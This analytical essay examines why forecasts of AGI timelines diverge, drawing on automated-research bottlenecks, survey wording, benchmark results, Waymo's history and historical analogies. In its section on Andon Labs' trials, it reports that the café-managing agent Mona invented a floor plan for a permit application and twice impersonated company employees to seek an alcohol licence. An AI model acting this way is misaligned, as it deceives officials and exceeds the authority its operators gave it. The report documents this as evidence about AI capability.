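In July 2026, Wiblin listed four unresolved questions that he thinks best explain why some people expect superintelligence by 2028 and others expect it 15 to 25 years from now. Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about one of them, whether a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research.

Wiblin thinks that if Anthropic replaced its entire staff with AI but had no extra chips, its rate of progress might only double, or might rise 10-fold or 20-fold. If superintelligence were ten years away at the old pace, doubling the pace would cut the wait to five years, and a 20-fold increase would cut it to six months.

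Those who expect a long wait note that Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. A researcher told Wiblin that some of his doctoral work from a decade ago, which took a year, would now take an afternoon, yet the field had advanced at a roughly constant pace. Better tools seem only to have offset the growing difficulty of the problems. Kokotajlo, however, argued in 2023 that existing algorithms left plenty of room for improvement. He thought his team at OpenAI could go about ten times as fast with AI engineers, even though they would do little to increase its supply of chips.

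METR's report on Anthropic supports a short distance for now, since it found no significant bottleneck over the next year. According to thezvi, METR's team did not start out expecting substantial acceleration. But people at Anthropic still direct the research, and the company's computing power has been growing, so the report can't show what would happen if AI did all the research with a fixed supply of chips.

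Forecasters also disagree about how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people. Those who expect a short distance think mediocre judgement is enough if AI is very fast and companies can run huge numbers of copies. Kokotajlo said in 2023 that AI without good research taste could still speed up progress greatly by doing the engineering. Those who expect a long distance think people will have to do whatever AI can't, and that AI may remain unable to do some of that work for many years after it has mastered software.

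Anthropic has tested one such skill, choosing a research direction. Wiblin reports that Mythos proposed a better direction 64% of the time in cases where Anthropic's researchers thought they had taken a wrong turn, but only 20% of the time where they thought they had chosen well. Anthropic picked the wrong-turn cases because people had made mistakes in them, and AI models judged which direction was better. Even the 20% could be valuable if researchers could tell which suggestions were good, but an AI working alone would have to tell for itself. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

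Current models may also lack something essential. Wiblin's candidates are original insight and the ability to learn from few examples in unfamiliar areas. If current training methods can't produce these abilities, developers will need new methods, and nobody can say how long that will take. Forecasters who expect a short distance can accept that this gap exists. Cotra thought in 2023 that developers could work around it, and Kokotajlo now thinks automated research will close it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030.

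OpenAI's mathematical result is weak evidence about whether AI is capable of insight. The model worked methodically through possible approaches until one succeeded, using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Wiblin sees no sudden rethinking of the problem in this process. He adds that human mathematicians also make most of their progress by patiently applying familiar tools, so the lack of a sudden insight may not be very significant.

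Wiblin's remaining question is how far reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improves AI at other work. If the gains carry over strongly to management or strategy, more of the same training might be enough to reach AGI. Otherwise, AI could become superhuman at programming but still be bad at running a shop. Kokotajlo's recipe of many short examples and a few long ones depends on a good deal of this transfer.

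The measured acceleration at Anthropic can't settle whether the remaining distance is short or long. Infobae notes that METR itself warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. AI still does much worse at messy tasks, which have unclear goals and slow feedback, and Wiblin knows of no test that shows whether the gap is closing. He suspects AI companies may know more from their own experiments, but they haven't published the results.

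A forecaster can expect AGI soon without being optimistic about all of these questions. If engineering skill is enough to start the loop and computing power doesn't hold it back, AI can then help find the missing abilities and better ways to train for messy work. This is essentially Kokotajlo's position, which explains why Erdil concentrates on the software-only singularity. If the loop is weak, developers have to overcome the other obstacles at closer to the current pace.

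### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Definitions can't explain a disagreement when two people give different dates for the same target. The forecasters in the 2023 dialogue all answered the same question, so the gap between them mostly reflected different expectations. The same is true of the 2026 estimates of 20% and more than 50%. Definitions explain part of the disagreement in the joint essay. Both teams accepted a working definition of strong AGI, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, so they wouldn't count an ability shown only in a laboratory.

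Wording can also change the answers when the targets are nearly the same. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that reach the first target should already have reached the second or be very close to it. Yet the median for occupations was 69 years later. In the 2022 survey, the medians were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years.

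Economic deployment, which Sarma and colleagues mention, should not explain much of the gap, because AI Impacts told respondents in both cases to consider feasibility rather than adoption. More likely, respondents think of short, well-defined exercises when they read "tasks" and of whole jobs, including their less well-defined parts, when they read "occupations". Whatever the cause, estimates that shift by decades with the wording are poor evidence of how far away AGI is.

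The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a single, demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have an excellent record of prediction.

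The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. They give an 80% chance to that happening, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. Kokotajlo gives a chance above 50% to a harder target, AI better than any human expert, arriving more than two decades before 2050. Definitions can't explain this gap either, because waiting for most panellists to agree that AGI exists might add a few years, but hardly twenty.

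The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Those results are mainly evidence about how fast progress is, and the experts could be wrong about speed but still right that a great deal remains to be done. But Erdil, who argued for the longer distance in both 2023 and 2026, now expects full automation ten years before the median expert expects AGI.

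## Does the remaining work grow as AI advances?

In 2023 Erdil could not say what AI was missing. Newman suggested a reason that same year in *The AI Progress Paradox*. He argued that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Each success uncovers more work, so estimates of the remaining distance can rise even while progress is fast. He counted AGI among these problems and expected it to take decades.

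One of Newman's examples was curing cancer. Researchers first needed drugs that attack cancer cells. They then found that a drug that worked for one patient failed for another, because cancer is many diseases. They also had to spare healthy tissue, reach the inside of solid tumours and prevent tumours from becoming resistant to the drugs through mutation. Newman wrote that a researcher from the 1970s would find today's treatments miraculous, yet cancer is still the second most common cause of death in the United States.

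Strictly speaking, only the known part of the work grows. Tumours were able to evade drugs before anyone had noticed the problem. A simple model shows how much such hidden work can matter. Suppose that a project starts with $K$ units of known work and that finishing each unit uncovers $r$ more. The total is

$$K(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{K}{1 - r}$$

as long as $r$ is less than 1. If $r$ is 0.5, the project is twice as long as it first appears, and if $r$ is 0.9, it is ten times as long. If $r$ is 1 or more, the work never ends. Newman wrote that the finish line for human-level AI appears to recede almost as quickly as people approach it, which puts $r$ just below 1. In that range the total is extremely sensitive, and moving from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it. Nobody knows $r$ for AGI, so the model can't supply a date.

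It does show a limit to Newman's argument. A forecaster who expects hidden work can multiply the first estimate by $1/(1-r)$ at the start. Kokotajlo did something like this in 2023 when he doubled his expected wait, which corresponds to an $r$ of 0.5. After that, the forecaster has reason to push the date back only if a newly discovered difficulty exceeds the allowance. Newman concluded that estimates extrapolated from current abilities are always likely to be optimistic, but estimates that already include such an allowance need not be.

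### Self-driving cars since 2007

Newman's main example was the self-driving car. In 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA held the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles on mock city streets, and the promising results set off a multibillion-dollar commercial race. Sixteen years later, cars from Waymo and Cruise had driven millions of miles without a driver, but Newman still judged them unready for general use.

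Engineers met the difficulties in sequence. A self-driving car had to stay in its lane before they could send it out among windblown rubbish, and it had to cope with rubbish before it could cover enough miles to meet fire crews. Some problems were a surprise. Newman knew of nobody who had foreseen that people would confuse the cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. One Cruise car had just driven into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete.

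Waymo's service then grew from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in early 2026, doubling about every six or seven months (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). By September it offered public driverless rides in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

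Waymo's driverless cars still need human help. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the company's filings with the state regulator. Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Its remote staff assisted cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles, a rate no better than in the second quarter. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months, resuming at the end of July. Federal agencies have investigated how its cars behave around school buses, and San Francisco officials worry about stalled cars that police or firefighters must deal with.

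These problems no longer stop the service from expanding. Reported collisions in California fell from 291 to 201 in a quarter when mileage rose 18%. A company can operate despite many rare difficulties if its staff can handle them remotely at an acceptable cost.

The history therefore supports Newman's account of the past better than it supports a forecast based on that account. About 17 years passed between an impressive demonstration and 50,000 rides a week. If engineers in 2007 had expected to need five years, $r$ would be about 0.7. But Newman wrote only a year or so before growth took off, and someone who judged the remaining distance by how often the goal had already receded would have had no warning of that growth.

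How much work remains also depends on the target. If the target is a car that can drive anywhere in any weather without help, no company has reached it yet. Uber's 13.5 billion trips in 2025 were about 500 times Waymo's annual rate in early 2026, but that gap reflects the size of the fleet more than how well the cars drive.

### Tests that AI passed without becoming general

Newman found the same pattern in tests of intelligence. Early computer scientists assumed that a machine would have to master thinking to play chess, because the only known chess players were people. Programmers then built decent chess programs that searched through possible moves, a method that had little to do with general intelligence. Newman thought almost anyone in 2018 would have said that the Advanced Placement biology exam required substantial reasoning. GPT-4 did very well on it, apparently by combining shallow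 reasoning with an enormous store of knowledge.

He saw that such tests used tasks a new employee could attempt within five minutes of arriving, and that none of the tasks required long periods of drafting and revising. He compared a series of these successes to a tennis player winning all four major tournaments, which is remarkable but leads nobody to conclude that the player will soon win the Tour de France.

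The essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues that when AI passes a hard test, observers rightly conclude that the AI is more general than they had thought, but fail to conclude that the test also requires less general intelligence than they had thought.

Suppose an observer gives a 20% chance that a system has some general ability. She thinks a system with the ability would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and a system without it would pass 10% of the time. A pass then raises her probability to 69%. If she realises that systems without the ability would pass half the time, a pass raises it only to 31%. But she may not learn this until after a system has passed.

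Recent tests have stayed hard for AI for only months. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* put the best AI score at about 0.5%. In July, the foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first ARC test but 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gave two scores for Astra from the same day, 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's working text. Only the first score is comparable with other models' scores. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

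Mathematics followed a similar course. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch had corrected the set in June and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but a correction of that size could not explain the rise.

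A month after AI systems got near-perfect scores on two very hard tests, OpenAI's agents still failed to finish about half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Evidently, AI still couldn't do a good deal of research work, though the agents were improving at that too.

### Trials of messy work

If Newman is right, AI should do much worse on messy tasks than on clean tests, because the tests leave out what makes those tasks difficult. Wiblin compares several trials, each closer to real jobs than the last. In the tidiest, OpenAI's GDPval, models and people do specific pieces of computer work from 44 occupations. When OpenAI released it in September 2025, the best models beat people about 40% of the time. By mid-2026, graders preferred the human answer over the one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. People graded the first results and AI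 models graded the later ones, so part of the gain may come from the change of graders.

Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 and has it run a simulated vending machine business to make as much money as it can. The best models' final balance rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, and the test's creators think a good human player would exceed $60,000. Another year of tenfold growth would more than close that gap. But the best strategy in the simulation is rather odd, relying on near-free stock from suppliers and very high-margin snacks, so matching people at it would be little evidence of how well models could run ordinary shops.

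AA-Briefcase, which appeared in mid-2026, gives models a month's worth of work in fields such as product management and industry strategy. They have to sort through thousands of disorganised files and balance the demands of different people. Claude Fable 5, the leading model, did many parts of the tasks well but completed a whole task only about 3% of the time.

The most realistic trials are two businesses set up by Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents with real money. An agent called Mona manages a café in Stockholm, and one called Luna manages a shop in San Francisco. People make the coffee and serve customers, while the agents decide what to stock, who to hire and how to spend the money. According to Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, Mona's instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for any new tools it needed.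 The balances in the table are from Wiblin.

| | Café in Stockholm | Shop in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Google's Gemini | Anthropic's Claude |
| Human staff | Two baristas | Two full-time workers |
| Balance at the start | $18,000 | $94,000 |
| Later balance | $2,000 after two months | $64,000 after about three months |
| Latest report | Fewer than ten purchases on most days (November) | No customers during a reporter's visit (September) |

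Mona handled much of the setup well. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was worse at running the café day to day. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Wiblin adds that Mona invented a floor plan for its outdoor seating application and twice impersonated Andon employees to try to get an alcohol licence.

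Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed some of the ordering mistakes on the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once. She explained that once a past order drops out of that text, Mona has no record of it (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). This is a small version of the missing long-term memory that Newman emphasised in 2023. But a stock list that Mona checked before every order might fix much of it, so the mistakes don't prove that the café needs a new kind of AI.

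The café's business has not recovered. It took in $5,700 in its first month or so, and a total of only $10,378 after two months. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November, the token cost of running Mona matched or exceeded the café's daily revenue on many days.

Luna started with $100,000 and a three-year lease. The shop's balances show a loss of about $10,000 a month, mostly because of rent, and at that rate the money would run out in early 2027. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) nevertheless called the shop "reportedly profitable" in April. Wiblin thinks Luna manages daily operations fairly well but gives almost no thought to long-term strategy. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays the reporter's verdict that the shop sold nothing useful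 and was losing money fast.

We can't easily tell how much of this is the agents' fault, because neither business has a human-run twin for comparison and most new cafés fail within a few years anyway. The café is also hard to find, and its signs are easy to miss. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026), which protects them but removes some of the freedom and risk a real manager would have. Still, few human managers would order food their staff can't cook, as one agent did. The trials are good evidence that AI can't yet do this job well, but much weaker evidence of how long that will last.

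### Useful without the missing abilities

Coding agents became useful for demanding work before acquiring every ability they lacked, which Newman's argument seems to rule out. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought they would need another decade. Other sceptics said that agents would have to become 100 times more reliable or learn continually from experience. Two months later Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, even though Wiblin saw no progress on continual learning.

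Wiblin's explanation is that models had become less likely to fail at any single step of a long task. If a task has $n$ steps, each with an independent chance $q$ of success, the chance of finishing is $q^n$. For a task of 50 steps, this gives:

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 93% | 3% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 99% | 61% |

So a modest improvement at each step can turn a nearly useless agent into a useful one, without any new ability. The first row also matches the score on AA-Briefcase. If those tasks are like long chains of independent parts, AI might master them suddenly. But real failures tend to cluster, as GPT-5's did on METR's tasks. More reliable steps also won't help with a task that a model can't do at all.

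*Views on when AGI comes* responds to a related argument, that nothing now stands in the way of AGI. It compares AGI to a bridge, which needs a working design to hold weight, even if nobody can see an obstacle to building it. It also questions claims that AI needs only one more ingredient, such as memory or self-play (learning by competing against copies of oneself). AlphaZero mastered board games through self-play, but a child's play is far richer, so a working example of an ingredient may be much weaker than the version AGI needs. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from the success of coding agents that AGI is near, but it doesn't explain why the agents succeeded without the ingredients that sceptics had called necessary.

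A goal can also appear to recede because people described it badly at first. Those who treated chess as a test of thinking hadn't defined thinking, and when programs won, they showed that chess was a poor test. Replacing it didn't put AGI any further away. Newman partly accepts this, since he says solving a problem reveals how it differed from general intelligence. But if observers can always replace a test after AI passes it, no success could show that AGI is near.

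Goals that describe a result in the world are harder to revise in this way. Wiblin says if Andon's shops made a profit and competed with human managers, he would take it as a strong sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs. An AI could still meet that standard through luck or a good location, but not by recalling facts about business.

### Multiplying the required steps

Another way to allow for hidden difficulty is to list every step that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. A well-known 2023 forecast, written for an Open Philanthropy contest, used this method to estimate the chance of transformative AGI by 2043. It defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at human cost or less. The probability for each step assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

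| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for work equal to a person's | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
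| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The ten steps have a geometric mean probability of about 58%, so no single step makes the target seem out of reach. Their combined probability is low because there are ten of them, and small errors in the same direction would change it greatly. If the average were 70%, the combined probability would be almost 3%, and at 80% it would be 11%.

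Critics objected that success at one step makes success at others more likely. Two independent steps with a 50% chance each will both succeed 25% of the time, but if success at the first raises the second's chance to 90%, both will succeed 45% of the time. The forecasters replied that they had allowed for this, and that their 46% for chips and power would have been far lower if they had not assumed the earlier steps succeeded. Their method is therefore mathematically sound, but people find it hard to imagine a world in which several unlikely things have already happened, so they may not raise the later probabilities enough.

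Another objection is that the list leaves out alternative routes. AI might reach the target without ever learning faster than people, because developers can train one system and copy it. A system that needed 20 years of experience could get it in two years if it ran ten times as fast as a person. Automated research could also help with several steps by improving algorithms, cutting costs and designing better robots. Some of the other steps describe delays more than requirements. For example, a war in 2035 would matter much less if companies had built AGI by 2032.

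The 16% estimate for running costs now looks too low for at least some work. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research in which AI completes METR's software tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. Raising that step to 90% would increase the total from 0.4% to 2.2%. But the step covers nearly all human work, and at the café, running Mona often costs more than the day's sales.

The result also depends on how finely a forecaster divides the work. If a step with a 50% chance is split into five, those five must average 87% each to give the same total. People who hesitate to give probabilities that high will get a lower total by making a longer list. The total could also be too high, because the list contains only obstacles that people could name in 2023. If Newman is right about hidden work, the list omits some necessary steps.

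## What can analogies show about the remaining distance?

Forecasters often argue from analogy instead of listing the required steps. They pick a journey or past project whose length is known and argue that the road to AGI is similar. In his May 2024 essay *Ways to think about AGI*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans suggests that people do this because nobody has a theory of general intelligence. He writes that if AI were like nuclear fission, we would know what to expect and what to do.

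To use an analogy to estimate the remaining distance, a forecaster has to assume answers to three questions: whether the present route leads to the goal, whether progress along it is steady or compounding, and where the goal is. People who disagree about AGI answer all three differently.

### Newman's boat and his athlete

Newman's Second Thoughts essay compares AI progress to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. He contrasted this with two pictures he thought people usually had in mind, a speedboat on a lake and a rower who tires and slows down after an early burst. The crossing takes a long time only because Newman made the ocean wide and gave the boat a steady speed. He chose the Pacific because he already believed that intelligence was wider than people appreciate, so a reader who thinks AI is crossing a lake can accept the rest of the image unchanged. The analogy also implies that the boat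 will reach the far shore if it keeps going, without anyone inventing a new vehicle. That fits badly with Newman's own view that AI needs several more breakthroughs.

His robot athlete fits that view better. Newman imagined a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing, and seems about to win everything. But it has never faced an opponent or worked with teammates. It turns out to rely on preprogrammed plans and can't react to other people's movements.

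The number of medals is therefore a poor measure of progress. If the robot has won gold in four of 40 events, and the other 36 all require the ability to react, it could stay at 10% of the golds for decades, or win most of the rest soon after engineers supply that ability.

This comparison at least suggests looking for missing abilities in kinds of work that AI has not yet tried. Andon Labs' café and shop are trials of such work. But Newman could decide what his robot lacked, whereas nobody knows whether AI's mistakes at the café have one common cause, or how hard that cause would be to fix.

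### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating early success as evidence of eventual success. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who applied the term to the belief that AI is inching along a continuum, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards a Moon landing.

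Hubert Dreyfus had used a similar image in the 1960s, and had also compared AI research to alchemy. He pointed out that people did eventually turn lead into gold, but only after they had given up alchemy and studied the atomic nucleus.

A monkey climbing a tree gets closer to the Moon with every branch, but it will never arrive, because trees have tops. The same conclusion follows for AI only if its progress is like climbing a tree, which the analogy assumes. A rocket that has just left the launch pad is no higher than the monkey, so an observer can't tell from height alone which of the two AI resembles.

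Dreyfus also put the treetop too low. He thought digital computers were already near their limit and could not handle everyday language or recognize varied, distorted patterns. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968) ridiculed him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

Dreyfus was closer to the truth about methods. Programs that followed explicit rules did prove brittle, as Mitchell describes, and researchers eventually turned to neural networks trained on data. But those networks also run on digital computers, so researchers did not need a new kind of machine. Even a forecaster who is right that the present method will fail can overestimate how much has to change.

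### Aeroplanes and an unknown planet

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares AI to aviation. He likens the decades of research before deep learning to work on balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to an engine good enough for powered flight. He expects AI to transform the world as aeroplanes did. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which will require someone to invent rockets because no improved aeroplane can get there.

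Brooks adds that we don't know how strong the gravity is. If two planets have the same density, surface gravity is proportional to diameter, and he thinks that chemical rockets would probably fail on a planet twice as wide as Earth. The rocket equation shows why. A rocket's weight with full tanks, divided by its weight with empty ones, must be at least

$$R = e^{\Delta v / u}$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed it has to gain and $u$ is the speed of its exhaust. At a fixed density, the speed needed to reach orbit is also proportional to the planet's diameter, so doubling the diameter squares $R$. If $R$ is 15 on Earth, it is 225 on a planet twice as wide and about 50,000 on one four times as wide. If AGI is anything like this, a small error about the difficulty could turn a feasible project into a hopeless one.

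However, engineers developed rockets while aeroplanes were still improving, and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, only 66 years after the first powered flight. Brooks says that another century of improvements to today's basic AI architecture would not produce human-level intelligence. Even if he is right, AGI could arrive much sooner, because researchers can develop a different architecture while others improve the current one. His analogy gives a reason to expect a new method, but it doesn't indicate how long that method will take to arrive.

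A reader objected that the space between Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas researchers will find useful fragments of minds on the way to human-level AI. He preferred a comparison with chemists, who learned to make increasingly complex organic molecules even though people had once thought this required a vital force. Under this analogy, gradual progress could lead to human-level AI.

Evans also uses the Moon, but as a contrast. Apollo's engineers had a theory of gravity, knew how far their rocket had to go and could predict what would happen if they made it 25% bigger. Isaac Newton could in principle have calculated from the specifications whether it would arrive. Nobody can do this for large language models, because nobody knows why they work so well, how large they can get or how far they have to go. Evans says they do seem to be getting close and may well get there.

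Evans also wrote that we can't plot people and ChatGPT on a chart and draw a line to where they meet. METR's time horizon now provides part of that chart, but not the point at which AI would equal a person. Evans's comparison has held up better than Newman's or Brooks's because he claims less.

### The Human Genome Project

People who expect AGI soon also have a favourite comparison, the Human Genome Project. It began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2007) recalls that sceptics thought it was failing after seven and a half years, when it had finished 1%. Seven more doublings would take 1% past 100%, and he says this is what happened.

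If a share $f$ of the work is complete, the number of doublings left is

$$n = \log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

and the work left, as a multiple of the work already done, is

$$w = \frac{1 - f}{f}$$

When $f$ is 1%, $n$ is 6.6 and $w$ is 99. The project would need less than seven more years with one doubling a year, but more than 740 years at the average speed of its first seven and a half years.

Kurzweil's story is right in outline, but some of his figures are wrong. In October 1998, *Science* published *New goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, which set a target of finishing the sequence by the end of 2003. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, called this goal "highly ambitious, even audacious", because only about 6% of the sequence was complete. *Toward a Complete Human Genome Sequence* reports that two laboratories alone had finished about 3.3%, so the share at the halfway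 point, in spring 1998, was probably nearer 4% than Kurzweil's 1%. He has also put the share after ten years at 2%, when it was about 20%.

With later counts, we can follow the project to its end. The figure for 2000 in the table's second row comes from an independent tally, Strategic Genomics' *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?* The figures for June 2000 and November 2001 come from articles in The Scientist, Walgate's *Public or private?* and Maher's *A Flood in Genomics*.

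| Date | Share finished | Doublings left | Work left, as a multiple of work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | 6% | 4.1 | 16 |
| About February 2000 | 18% | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| June 2000 | 24% | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| November 2001 | 55% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| April 2003 | All that the project had set out to read | 0 | 0 |

At first the finished share doubled about every ten months. Later it grew more steadily, by 31 percentage points in the 17 months to November 2001 and by roughly 40 in the 17 months after that. If it had doubled every year from June 2000, the project would have finished in mid-2002, about nine months earlier than it did.

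The doublings also came partly from a decision to spend more, and that decision was not guaranteed. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* reports that the project had read less than 15% of the genome in 11 years when competition from a company, Celera, prompted a large increase in resources.

The remaining distance also depended on the definition of "finished". In June 2000, 24% of the genome had reached the required accuracy of 99.99%, but 87% had at least been sequenced. By the looser standard, the project was a fifth of a doubling from the end instead of two doublings. Its leaders could also limit which parts of the genome they set out to read. Strategic Genomics calculates that the finished sequence came to about 92% of the expected length, partly because the genome was smaller than expected and partly because the project excluded some complex regions.

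Transforming medicine was a much more distant goal than sequencing the genome. Kurzweil himself calls the completed sequence just the beginning of the "more daunting process" of understanding it. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* cites New York Times reporting that, ten years after the first draft, patients had seen few of the promised benefits. The share of the genome sequenced would have been little help in forecasting when genetics would transform medicine.

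For sequencing the genome, the Human Genome Project had a working method, output that compounded for much of the project's life, and a known total. According to Fortune, Kurzweil believes that humanity's technological growth is now near a point similar to when the project had sequenced 1% of the genome. But that percentage came from dividing the letters read by the letters in the genome, and nobody has a comparable total for AGI.

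If progress compounds, not knowing the remaining distance would cause a smaller error in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is 1% of the way to advanced capability when it is really 0.01% of the way. AI would then have 13.3 doublings left instead of 6.6, and at four months per doubling the wait would be 4.4 years instead of 2.2. At constant speed, the same mistake would make the actual wait about 100 times as long as the forecast.

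This part of the genome project comparison is the most valuable to people who expect AGI soon, but it works only if the quantity that doubles measures how much of AGI has been achieved. METR's time horizon could keep doubling on tasks that a computer can grade while AI remained unable to manage a café. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like this, so citing the genome project against them assumes that they are wrong.

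### Rising water

Hans Moravec, another roboticist, compared the growth of computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills. Arithmetic was in the lowlands and flooded early. Chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and moving around, hand-eye coordination and dealing with people were on the high peaks. In this analogy, AI can reach every skill without a new method as long as computing power keeps growing, even without the steady doublings of the genome story.

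Forecasters would still need to know the height of the peaks, and Moravec's paradox suggests that people are bad at judging it. Mitchell quotes his remark that computers can match adults at intelligence tests or checkers more easily than they can match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He thought that these skills had evolved over a billion years, and that people are so good at them that they don't notice how difficult they are.

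Moravec's picture fits the uneven results of 2026, when one AI model solved research-level mathematics problems and another ordered eggs for a café without a stove. It explains why AI can be superhuman at one thing and poor at another, but it doesn't show when AI will reach the last peak. Mitchell describes a continuing debate over whether larger networks and more data would be enough to get there.

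### Flight, fission and the choice of examples

The histories of flight and nuclear energy show that experts can dismiss a breakthrough shortly before it happens. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, and they flew in 1903. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of practical atomic power in 1933, nine years before physicists in Chicago ran a controlled chain reaction. But Rutherford was judging the methods of his time, and nobody discovered fission until 1938. His mistake shows that a discovery can suddenly shorten the remaining distance, but forecasters can't use it to tell whether such a discovery is near.

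AI researchers have often made the opposite mistake. Mitchell quotes Herbert Simon, who said in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and Claude Shannon, who in 1961 expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Evans quotes Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Evans says such errors are a reason to hesitate but don't show that today's experts are wrong.

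| Comparison | Does the present route lead to the goal? | What is progress like? | Where is the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedboat on the Pacific | Yes | Steady | Far away, by assumption |
| Robot athlete | Not without new abilities | Uneven | Unknown |
| Monkey in a tree | No | Stops at the treetop | Out of reach |
| Aeroplanes and the Moon | No | Fast, but in the wrong vehicle | Unknown, because gravity is unknown |
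| Contrast with Apollo | Unknown | Fast | Unknown |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Compounding | Known |
| Rising water | Yes | Continuous | On peaks of unknown height |
| Flight and fission | Yes, after new discoveries | Sudden | Nearer than experts thought |

Whether a comparison makes AGI look near or far depends on the assumptions in its row, which are the ones the two sides dispute. Brooks admits that he held his belief first and then looked for an analogy that worked. Most people probably do the same without saying so, and there are plenty of historical examples to choose from. Flight alone can support both sides, since it arrived much sooner than Wilbur Wright expected, but the speed record for jet aircraft has stood since 1976. Self-driving cars were a standard example of slow progress until Waymo began to expand quickly.

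People choose historical analogies after the outcomes are known. Suppose experts described 100 technologies as decades away, and five of them arrived within five years. Someone who collects surprising successes will find five stories. If experts had said the same of only ten technologies and five had arrived that early, the collector would find the same five stories. The chance of an early arrival is 5% in the first case and 50% in the second, but we can't tell from the stories which case we are in. Collecting famous disappointments causes the same problem in reverse.

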